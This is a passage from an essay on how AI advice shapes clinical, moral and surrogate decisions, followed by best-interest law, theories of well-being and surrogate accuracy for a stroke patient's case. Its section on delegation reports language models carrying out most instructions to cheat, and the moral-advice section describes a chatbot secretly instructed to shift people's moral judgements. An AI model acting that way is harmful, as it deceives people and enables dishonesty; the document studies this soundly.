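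In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these. Citations seemed to matter a great deal. When physicians thought a cited source supported CORA's wrong answer, they gave up the right one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. But the result is awkward for the US Food and Drug Administration, which expects clinicians to guard against errors by reviewing the basis for a recommendation. A physician who finds a plausible citation may wrongly feel she has checked the answer.

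How serious this looks depends on which decisions we count. The 17 lost answers are 35% of the cases in which a physician could have resisted CORA's mistake, but only 2% of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, while good advice fixed a wrong judgement in only 29. Time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong advice more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A hospital needs the rate across all decisions to estimate harm to its patients, but if it relies on physicians as a safeguard, it also needs the much higher rate among cases where the tool is wrong.

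The most encouraging result comes from intensive care. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 US critical care physicians six difficult treatment decisions, along with advice from a system known to perform worse on complex cases. Physicians who saw a plain recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the recommendation.

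Physicians who received less prescriptive advice did worse, at 42.9%. Sivaraman and colleagues think a plain but weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. If so, vaguer advice is a poor way to protect a clinician's independence.

### Moral advice

Ana's daughter has to decide whether a severely disabled life would be worth living for her mother. Researchers can count mistakes in diagnosis because a diagnosis has a right answer, but nobody can mark her decision right or wrong.

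In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against. The researchers then showed each of their US participants one of these answers and asked them to judge a version of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path.

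Of those who read ChatGPT's advice in favour of pushing the stranger, 63% thought it was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against. When the researchers attributed the same texts to a moral adviser, the figures were 72% and 17%. Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgement without any advice. But the judgement they thought they would have made also depended on which advice they had read, so many had evidently adopted the advice as their own view. They were a little more realistic about other people, since only 67% thought the other participants would have judged the same without advice.

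The experiment probably overstates the effect on ordinary readers. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice, which left out people who had barely read it. Everyone received advice, so we don't know what they would have thought without it.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a follow-up with 1,269 people in which the reasons were removed from some of ChatGPT's answers. With reasons, 70% endorsed pushing the stranger if the advice was in favour and 27% if it was against. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%, so the effect was no weaker. Krügel and his colleagues suspect that people in a dilemma welcome any way out of it. They also note that ChatGPT had since stopped taking sides on the trolley problem, though everyday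 dilemmas are harder for a chatbot to recognise.

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 people in total. ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but people did not readily change some decisions, including those based on negative emotions.

More recent experiments use conversations rather than a single text. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one arguing from moral rules and the other from consequences. Each group moved towards its chatbot's principle. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and by 0.98 in consequence-based thinking. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Participants judged the same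 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people, with an average age of 23, to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a neutral one. When the chatbot pushed for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and to 7.0 two weeks later. When it pushed for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they did not notice the persuasion.

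These changes are harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing again. The neutral conversations are a weak check for this drift, because ratings in them averaged 5.4 to begin with. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation.

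*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, suggests that such effects may not last. Robot advisers changed people's moral choices as much as human advisers did, but people often moved back towards their original preferences when they heard a different view. Ana's daughter will probably talk to nurses and relatives as well as the physician, which may give her the same chance to reconsider.

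Changing your mind after hearing good moral advice is sensible. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, asked 187 people, including scholars and clergy, to compare GPT-4's advice with that of the New York Times's ethics columnist. Participants found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's. The trolley experiments are more worrying because participants tended to accept whichever answer they were given, and most then believed they would have reached it alone.

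### Handing the task over

People may behave differently again when a machine carries out the task for them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make more money by lying.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. The machine took instructions in one of three ways, and the percentage of honest participants varied enormously:

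| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make cheating more comfortable because people can turn a dial towards profit and have the machine misreport the roll, without having to write the lie as a rule ("if the die shows 1, report 6").

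The 15% figure is close to the 14% that random choice would produce, because the dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. However, the main results also held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls.

When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether the instructions were for a person or a language model. Across the die game and a similar game about tax, people carried out 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. The language models carried out more of them, about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often.

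It is less clear that delegation reduces people's sense of responsibility. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so they did not measure the reduced sense of responsibility that they use to explain the cheating. Other games have had different results. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people became more cooperative when artificial agents acted for them in a game about avoiding a shared loss. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, letting people secretly delegate to a language model did not lower payoffs.

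Hospitals and insurers choose how to instruct their software. A manager who writes "propose comfort care if the chance of independence is below 25%" has to consider that rule and can expect to defend it. If she instead tells the system to "reduce unnecessary days in intensive care", she may get much the same result without deciding which patients should lose treatment.

### The child-welfare hotline

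Experiments usually involve invented cases, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to study real ones. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Officials later discovered that the tool had calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score.

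De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, but only about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated families with wrongly low scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had chosen well.

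Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. The tool marked its highest-risk calls for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. Workers investigated 66% of calls with this label and 57% of those that had it by mistake. So they followed the label in most of the mistaken cases, though many of these families may have had fairly high scores anyway.

The workers may never have realised that the tool was faulty. They could hear the caller and look up the family's records, which still held the correct information, and may simply have formed their own opinion. A hospital would want Ana's physician to do the same. But most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, and De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the workers mainly against the tool's recalculated score, which is only another estimate of risk.

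### Human and machine together

A team can catch some of a tool's errors and still do no better than the tool alone, because people also overrule good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

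The result depended on who was stronger. If the humans were better than the AI, the team did better than both (*g* = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). Three tasks illustrate the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
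| Dermatology questions | 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% |

The first two rows come from one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis. The dermatology row comes from Chanda and colleagues, whose counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The physicians improved a lot with CORA's help, but they would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People who are bad at it can't tell the machine's mistakes from their own. In Douer and Meyer's experiment, for example, students overrated their ability and ignored a strong system too often.

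Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers and extract data. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included results for the AI alone. Teams tended to do better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. The human checks on the AI agents' work were also small.

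Trials with physicians fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it had 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but the physician and the AI together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

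As models improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and human review of their forecasts may increasingly lower accuracy. This doesn't settle who should decide about Ana, because the experiments all measure performance against a known standard, such as the right diagnosis, and there is no such standard for how much her mother's independence should matter.

### Green's case against oversight rules

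Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, some require that a human be able to overrule the algorithm, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight.

His first claim is that people can't do what these policies require. Staff tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. American judges, for example, often rejected recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that they were harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. It is also odd for an agency to buy an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

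Green's second claim is that the policies do harm, because they make faulty tools seem safe. He discusses a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, although it knew of concerns about errors and bias. The court relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, and if it does, it needs to be good enough to do so.

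Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to the wrong person. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who said the technology had not failed. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the chief and the vendors were more responsible than the officers, because the decision to use the system was theirs. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, but here the oversight rules create it.

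He would require institutions to show that a tool is suitable and that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it.

Some of this is now out of date. The SCHUFA ruling made it harder to avoid European law by adding a token human, and Britain's new test includes how far a decision relied on profiling. The claim about blame is the most durable, because it holds even if people are fairly good at catching errors. Ana's physician might catch half of a tool's mistakes and still be blamed for the rest.

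The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too strong as a general rule. The hotline workers and the critical care physicians both improved on faulty output, and Green mentions the hotline as an exception. He also accepts that better design might help, and calls this an open question.

### When oversight works

De-Arteaga and colleagues emphasise the hotline workers' advantages: they could see the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. New workers who have always had a score might do worse. The tool also gave no explanation, which may have encouraged workers to check the records. These explanations are informed guesses, since nobody varied the conditions one at a time.

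Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions even with the mammogram in front of them, so access to the evidence is not enough to stop people from following bad advice. More experienced radiologists did better, which fits the finding that human-machine teams benefit when the human is good at the task. General training in AI seems to be a weak substitute for experience, judging by the physicians in Pakistan.

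A warning about the particular case can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1. The model's advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped.

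The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that human-AI teams had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI explained itself, but in their 2024 analysis they found that explanations had no effect. In an experiment described in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

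Ana's physician meets some of these conditions. He has examined her, he can read her scans, and he probably treated stroke patients before the hospital bought the tool. But he is judging a forecast for a year from now, and people find it much harder to spot a bad forecast than a mislabelled image. Ana's daughter is in a weaker position because she has no medical evidence of her own and hears the forecast from a physician who may already have accepted it. But she knows her mother, so she is better placed to question the assumptions about what Ana would value.

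It is hard to say how far the laboratory results apply to families deciding for a patient. In the experiments, the patients were fictional, the participants decided alone within minutes, and the advice often had an error rate far higher than a hospital would tolerate. A family usually has days and several people to talk to, which should weaken the influence of any one forecast. But if people follow moral advice because they want relief from a dilemma, an exhausted daughter may want that relief more than a volunteer considering a trolley problem.

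*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, so the physicians were probably not copying the chatbot's output. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

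Ana's case also lacks the feedback that exposes errors elsewhere. When hotline workers sent someone to visit a family, the county learned something about whether the risk was real. If Ana's daughter stops treatment because of a forecast that is too pessimistic, Ana will die, and her death will seem to confirm the forecast.

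## What a person's best interest is

To say whether a decision about Ana was a good one, we would need to know what it should achieve. The usual answer is her best interest, meaning what is best for her, all things considered. People often confuse this with three other aims:

| Aim | Question about Ana | How it can differ from best interest |
|---|---|---|
| Medical benefit | Will the treatment improve her health or keep her alive? | Antibiotics might cure her pneumonia but prolong a life that holds nothing for her |
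| Substituted judgement | What would she have chosen? | She might have chosen to die sooner to spare her daughter the work of caring for her |
| Following present wishes | What does she want now? | If she wakes up confused, she might pull at the tube that is helping her breathe |

All three matter when we judge Ana's best interest. The disagreement is about how much weight each should have.

### The checklist in English law

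In England and Wales, anyone who decides for an adult without capacity must act in that person's best interests. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* imposes this duty but does not define the term. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that it covers too wide a range of decisions for a definition. Section 4 of the Act lists steps instead. Whoever decides for Ana must:

- avoid judging merely by her age, appearance or condition
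- consider whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when
- involve her as far as is practicable
- have no desire to bring about her death as a motive, if the treatment is keeping her alive
- consider her past and present wishes and feelings (especially anything she wrote down), her beliefs and values, and whatever else she would have taken into account
- consult anyone she named, the people who care for her or take an interest in her welfare, and anyone with legal authority to act for her

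Some of these steps could change what happens to Ana. If she might regain capacity within a month, that is a reason to keep treating her until she can decide for herself, so a physician following the list would have to consider a time-limited trial. He also could not assume that life with a disability must be bad, which is almost exactly the example in the official notes.

According to the notes, no factor on the list has priority over another, and the decision-maker has to balance them all. Two careful physicians could therefore complete every step and reach opposite conclusions. Outside court, each would comply with the Act if they reasonably believed that their own choice was best for her.

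Ana's daughter would have less power in an English hospital than in the example so far. She could refuse treatment on her mother's behalf only if Ana had given her a lasting power of attorney that expressly covered life-sustaining treatment. Otherwise, the physician would have to consult her but would not need her consent. If everyone agreed that continuing treatment was not in Ana's best interests, the hospital could stop it without going to court.

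A recent court case tested what happens when doctors and a patient's family disagree. New Law Journal's *Court of Appeal rules on clinical decisions & mental capacity* (2026) describes a man who never regained consciousness after a severe stroke. His doctors saw no prospect of recovery, but his family believed he was showing signs of responding. He died on the morning of the hearing. The Court of Appeal held that the best-interests test applies to every treatment decision about an adult without capacity, including those that doctors regard as purely clinical. In August 2026, Evangelicals Now's *Court questions* (2026) reported that the Supreme Court would decide whether the health service has a legal duty to take such disputes to court.

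### The patient's point of view

The leading case on the Act concerns David James, a professional musician in his late sixties who went into hospital in May 2012 and became dependent on a ventilator. A stroke, a cardiac arrest and repeated infections left him severely disabled, with very limited awareness. He still seemed pleased to see his wife and son and seemed to enjoy watching videos on his son's phone.

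The hospital asked the Court of Protection, which deals with people who lack capacity, to rule out three treatments if James got worse: drugs for dangerously low blood pressure, a machine to do the work of his kidneys, and resuscitation. The judge refused, giving great weight to James's close family life. The Court of Appeal reversed his decision later that month, and James died on 31 December.

The appeal judges gave different reasons. Sir Alan Ward thought that treatment was futile unless it had a real prospect of curing or easing the underlying illness, and that James's wishes had to give way to his medical interests. Lady Justice Arden started from James's wishes but thought that, if in doubt, the court should assume he would want what a reasonable person would want.

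In the UK Supreme Court's *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (2013), Lady Hale held that decision-makers must consider a patient's welfare in the widest sense, including its social and psychological aspects. They must also try to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude to the treatment would be. She held that recovery could mean returning to a quality of life the patient would consider worthwhile, even without good health, and that it was not for others to say such a life was not worth living.

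Lady Hale kept best interest distinct from substituted judgement. She said that a patient's wishes need not prevail, that they may be impossible to discover, and that illness may have changed them. But she treated preferences as part of a person's good. For example, she said it can't be in a patient's best interests to serve him food he dislikes when equally nutritious food is available. She agreed with the Court of Appeal's result because James had deteriorated badly by the time of its hearing.

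Her judgment also means that a hospital should ask whether it is in Ana's interests to *give* her ventilation, rather than to withdraw it, because doctors need a justification for invading a patient's body. There is a strong presumption in favour of keeping Ana alive, but it is no stronger if she is already on a ventilator.

### Putting the person's wishes first

American practice usually ranks the standards. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock put the patient's own instructions first. If there are none, the surrogate uses substituted judgement, and she turns to best interest only if too little is known about what the patient would have chosen. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* notes that courts have also put substituted judgement, when available, ahead of best interest.

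Suppose Ana once visited a friend in a nursing home and said afterwards that she would never want to live like that. An American surrogate would ask what this remark shows about what Ana would choose now, and would follow it if it was clear enough. An English physician would treat the remark as important evidence but would still have to decide what was best for her.

The American order therefore depends on how much evidence of a patient's wishes is required. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require "clear and convincing" evidence of a patient's wishes before her parents could stop her tube feeding. Under a rule that strict, one remark about a nursing home might count for little. A looser rule would let a surrogate act on a guess, and relatives' guesses are often wrong.

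Some disability advocates want to stop using best interest as a standard for adults. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In 2014, the committee that monitors the convention argued that best-interest decisions for adults are incompatible with this article. Nobody may overrule an ordinary adult's choice about her own life just because it is bad for her, so the committee considers it discriminatory to do this to people with impaired decision-making. It wants states to help people make their own decisions. If serious efforts to discover a person's will fail, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

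The argument is persuasive for people who can express a view but are ignored. For Ana, who can't express one, the committee's standard would work much like substituted judgement. The standard is harder to apply when a person's will and preferences conflict. A delirious man who has always wanted to live may keep pulling out his breathing tube, and someone else has to decide whether that lifelong wish or his present behaviour shows what he wants. The convention also keeps best interest as a primary consideration for disabled children, who may have no settled will to interpret.

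### Three theories of well-being

To say what is best for Ana overall, we need some view of what makes a life go well. Philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three groups, as Derek Parfit did in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A hedonist would ask whether Ana, if she survived, would be in pain or frightened from day to day, and whether she could enjoy food, music and visitors. Her earlier opinions about disability would matter only as clues to how she would feel. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that could give you any pleasant experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how their lives feel.

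Desire theorists think that a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, or what she would want if she were well informed. They would ask what Ana hoped for in her old age, how she felt about depending on others, and whether she knew what that was like. One difficulty is that people want many things that have nothing to do with their own good. In Parfit's example, you meet a stranger with a serious illness and want her to recover. If she recovers years later and you never hear of it, your life seems no better for it.

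Objective-list theorists think that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Friendship, knowledge and achievement are common examples. The question for Ana would be which of these she could still have. She might never read again but still be close to her grandchildren. The obvious worry is who decides what goes on the list. It seems odd to tell a woman that something is good for her if she has never cared about it.

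The three theories often agree, since people tend to want and enjoy their friendships. They disagree if Ana always dreaded dependence but would be fairly content in a nursing home with her family around her. A hedonist would rate that life well above death, while a desire theorist might rate it below. The earlier calculation depended on how much value a severely disabled life has, so the choice of theory could determine whether Ana lives, even if everyone agreed on the forecast and every fact about her.

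The Act doesn't choose between these theories. Its checklist covers feelings, wishes and values, and the decider has to settle any conflict among them.

### Do judges' values fill the gap?

John Coggon and Camillia Kong, in *From Best Interests to Better Interests* (2021), argue that the Act's principles conflict. Under one principle, an unwise decision alone does not mean that a person lacks capacity. Under another, decisions made for people who lack capacity must be in their best interests.

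When Parliament debated the Act, ministers defended unwise decisions as part of being an individual. They also said that best interest had to be objective, mainly to keep out the decider's personal values. Judges have often used objectivity instead to discount the values of the person concerned. In a 2009 case about a man's will, Mr Justice Lewison said that a decider should not knowingly make an unwise decision merely because the person would have made it. This makes wisdom a test, although it isn't in the Act's checklist, and judges have to decide what counts as wise. Coggon and Kong find that they rely on financial prudence, physical welfare and the value of preserving life.

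In one case, a woman in a minimally conscious state had earlier made clear that she would not want treatment in that condition. The judge ordered treatment to continue, partly because she had never made a formal advance decision. But her brain injury happened four years before the Act's rules on such decisions came into force. In 2019, another judge approved a planned caesarean for a woman who had consistently wanted a vaginal birth. She gave birth naturally before he finalised his judgment, and he acknowledged that people can confound judges' assessments.

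Coggon and Kong see a dilemma. If a person's wishes prevail however unwise they are, best interest loses much of its meaning. If judges check whether those wishes are wise, the judges' own values may settle the case, which ministers said the law would prevent. The UN committee would accept the first result, but Coggon and Kong have serious reservations about its reading of the convention. They don't choose a side, but they think the judges' reasoning is far from arbitrary, since it resembles Aristotle's idea that a wise person can tell what is good in a particular situation.

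One reply is that the two principles don't conflict, because the rule about unwise decisions helps determine whether a person keeps control of a choice, and the best-interests rule applies only after she has lost that control. For example, a man can be allowed to gamble away his savings even if his trustee is forbidden to do it for him.

The courts have also given more weight to the person's own values since *Aintree*. In a 2020 case that Coggon and Kong quote, Mr Justice Hayden said that a person's wishes are not decisive but are "highly likely" to be reflected in what the court orders. Inner Temple Library's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) describes the case of YD, who had been in a prolonged disorder of consciousness since October 2024. The court refused to approve the withdrawal of his treatment, which illustrates that continuing treatment can be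 in a patient's best interests even when his medical position looks hopeless.

This reply shows that "irreconcilable", Coggon and Kong's word for the conflict, is too strong, but it doesn't remove the gap. The caesarean case came six years after *Aintree*. Hempsons' *Testing the limits of best interests* describes a court that accepted that stopping life-sustaining treatment would go against a patient's beliefs and values, but still had to weigh her interests more widely. Judges can at least say openly which values they rely on, so that others can challenge them.

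### A newborn with no preferences

Courts can't look to a patient's own values if the patient has never had any. *Surrogate decision making in crisis*, a case that ethicists and lawyers discussed in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, concerns Baby T, an extremely premature baby on life support with a suspected brain injury. The woman who gave birth to Baby T had agreed to carry the baby for a male couple (Earp, 2022, *Meta-surrogate decision making and artificial intelligence*). She had a brain haemorrhage before the delivery and is unconscious. The couple expected to raise the child, but a court had not yet made them the legal parents.

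Substituted judgement is impossible here, because there is nothing Baby T would have chosen. Desire theories give almost no guidance either. That leaves the baby's likely pain and pleasure, and whatever goods a severely disabled child could have.

A real case was very similar. Baby J was born about seven weeks early, after his mother's heart had stopped for forty minutes. She survived with a brain injury and could not make decisions about him, and nobody knew who his father was. In *Re J (A Child) (Withdrawal of Ventilation)* (2025), Mr Justice McKendrick of the High Court tried to take the baby's point of view, as *Aintree* requires, and called this "an almost impossible task". He relied instead on what doctors and nurses had seen. The baby arched his body in discomfort, needed suctioning every two hours and had already had his morphine doubled. His brain would not recover. The judge ruled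 that ventilation was no longer in his best interests.

Baby T's outlook is less certain, so it matters more who decides. In *Surrogate decision making in crisis* (2021), Jackson, Horsey and Spearman show that the law is complicated. The birth mother is the legal mother, and the couple's position depends on whether either man is the genetic father and whether she was married. Jackson and colleagues think a court should probably be involved. In Pillay, Noureldein and colleagues' *Commentary to 'surrogate decision making in crisis'* (2022), clinicians accept legal advice that they have the authority to decide for now, but they don't think they should determine the baby's quality of life alone, and they want to include the couple.

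In *Surrogate uncertainty*, Wilkinson would first ask whether the child's prognosis is so poor that treatment must stop, or so good that it must continue. In either case, the only remaining problem is how to carry out the decision lawfully. Between these extremes is what he calls the zone of parental discretion, where neither choice would clearly harm the child and doctors normally defer to parents. He thinks the ethical reasons for deferring apply to the couple as much as to biological parents. He would also ask the birth mother's partner or friends about her values.

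Waiting for Baby J's mother to recover was also a choice, even if it might seem the fairest one. One consultant warned that the baby's breathing might improve just enough for him to survive indefinitely, with great suffering. The judge refused to wait two more weeks for her.

### Margo's two sets of interests

Margo had Alzheimer's disease, and a medical student who visited her described her as remarkably happy. She painted, enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. Suppose she now gets pneumonia, which antibiotics would easily cure.

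Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguished experiential interests in enjoying life from critical interests in living the kind of life one believes is good. Margo can no longer think about her life as a whole, but a long final stage that she would have found degrading could still make that life worse. On his view, letting her die respects her autonomy and is also best for her.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that people sign such documents knowing little about how dementia will feel, and can't reconsider once they have it. She also doubted that everyone cares about the overall shape of their life as much as Dworkin supposed. The woman is happy now, and she would die for the sake of convictions she no longer has.

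Dresser's objection is strongest if Margo filled in a form at her lawyer's office and never looked at it again, and much weaker if she had nursed her own mother through dementia and renewed the document every year. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that many people with dementia still value things, such as being useful or seeing their family, even if they can't plan their lives. If Margo's painting matters to her in that way, it is more than a pleasant experience, and Dworkin's division between the two kinds of interest is harder to defend.

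In England, a valid advance decision that applied to the pneumonia would be binding, and the best-interests test would not be used. But a decision is not valid if the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it, and it is doubtful whether happily painting every day would count. Without a valid decision, the best-interests checklist would include both her past and present wishes, but no rule for ranking them.

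### People who adapt

Margo lost the ability to judge her earlier instructions, but many people with new disabilities keep that ability and change their minds. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, usually after a stroke. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. The researchers had invited 168 people, and the happier ones may have been more likely to reply.

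Adaptation is often incomplete. In two large national surveys that followed people before and after they became disabled, Richard Lucas (2007) found that their average satisfaction with life dropped and recovered little over the following years.

If a patient has adapted to her condition and has capacity, her own view determines what is in her best interest. Some philosophers worry that people in bad circumstances learn to want less, so their contentment is weak evidence that their lives are going well. This worry is a reason to offer better care and equipment, but a poor one for telling someone that she is wrong to value her life.

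Ana's case is harder because the decision comes before any adaptation. Suppose her remark about the nursing home meant that she considered severe disability somewhat worse than death, the view that favoured comfort care in the earlier calculation. If after a year she would value such a life half as much as independence, the same calculation favours continuing treatment. Substituted judgement uses the first view because she held it before the stroke. A decider acting in her best interest has to consider both, though the second is a prediction that may be wrong about her even if it is right about most people.

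### Three questions for any decider

Disputes about best interest are easier to follow if we separate three questions, which a human or a machine would have to answer:

1. **What will happen?** This is a matter for forecasts, for example of Ana's chance of living independently or the amount of pain that a ventilator will cause her.
2. **How much does it matter to this person?** This value judgement depends on her values and experiences, and on which theory of well-being the decider accepts.
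3. **Who is entitled to settle it?** This depends on law and ethics, and someone can have the authority to decide without knowing the answers to the other two.

An expert on one question may wrongly assume that he has also answered another. In David James's case, an independent specialist first advised that even the treatment James was already receiving was inappropriate, because James would never work as a musician again. The specialist was qualified to predict this, but not to conclude from it that James's life wasn't worth prolonging. He later withdrew the remark, and the judge gave his opinion no additional weight.

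Baby T's clinicians avoided this mistake. They could estimate the chance of disability and had been told they were legally in charge, but they still sought others' help in judging what kind of life would be good for the child.

For Ana, the forecasting tool helps with the first question, her daughter knows most about the second, and the answer to the third depends on which country she is in. A preference predictor would be another source of evidence on the second question.

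## Predicting what a person would choose

Close relatives often wrongly predict what a patient would choose, even when, like Ana's daughter, they know the patient better than anyone at the hospital does. In 2006, David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies in which patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical illnesses and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 54% to 68% for such studies.

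Random guessing, which would get half of these yes-or-no questions right, is a lenient comparison. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, a stranger could be right 70% of the time by always answering "refuse".

Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found in 2001 that surrogates tend to assume the patient wants what they would want themselves. Families may also have different priorities from the patient. *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients* compared 218 patients with their relatives. Independence in daily life was a priority for 88% of the patients and 65% of the relatives, while living longer was a priority for 37% of the patients and 52% of the relatives. A relative who decided according to their own priorities would tend to choose more life-prolonging treatment than the patient wanted.

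Howard and colleagues cite studies in which talking with patients beforehand about their wishes did not make surrogates' predictions more accurate. Giving surrogates a prognosis and exercises to clarify the patient's values did not help either. Physicians predict patients' choices even less accurately than relatives do.

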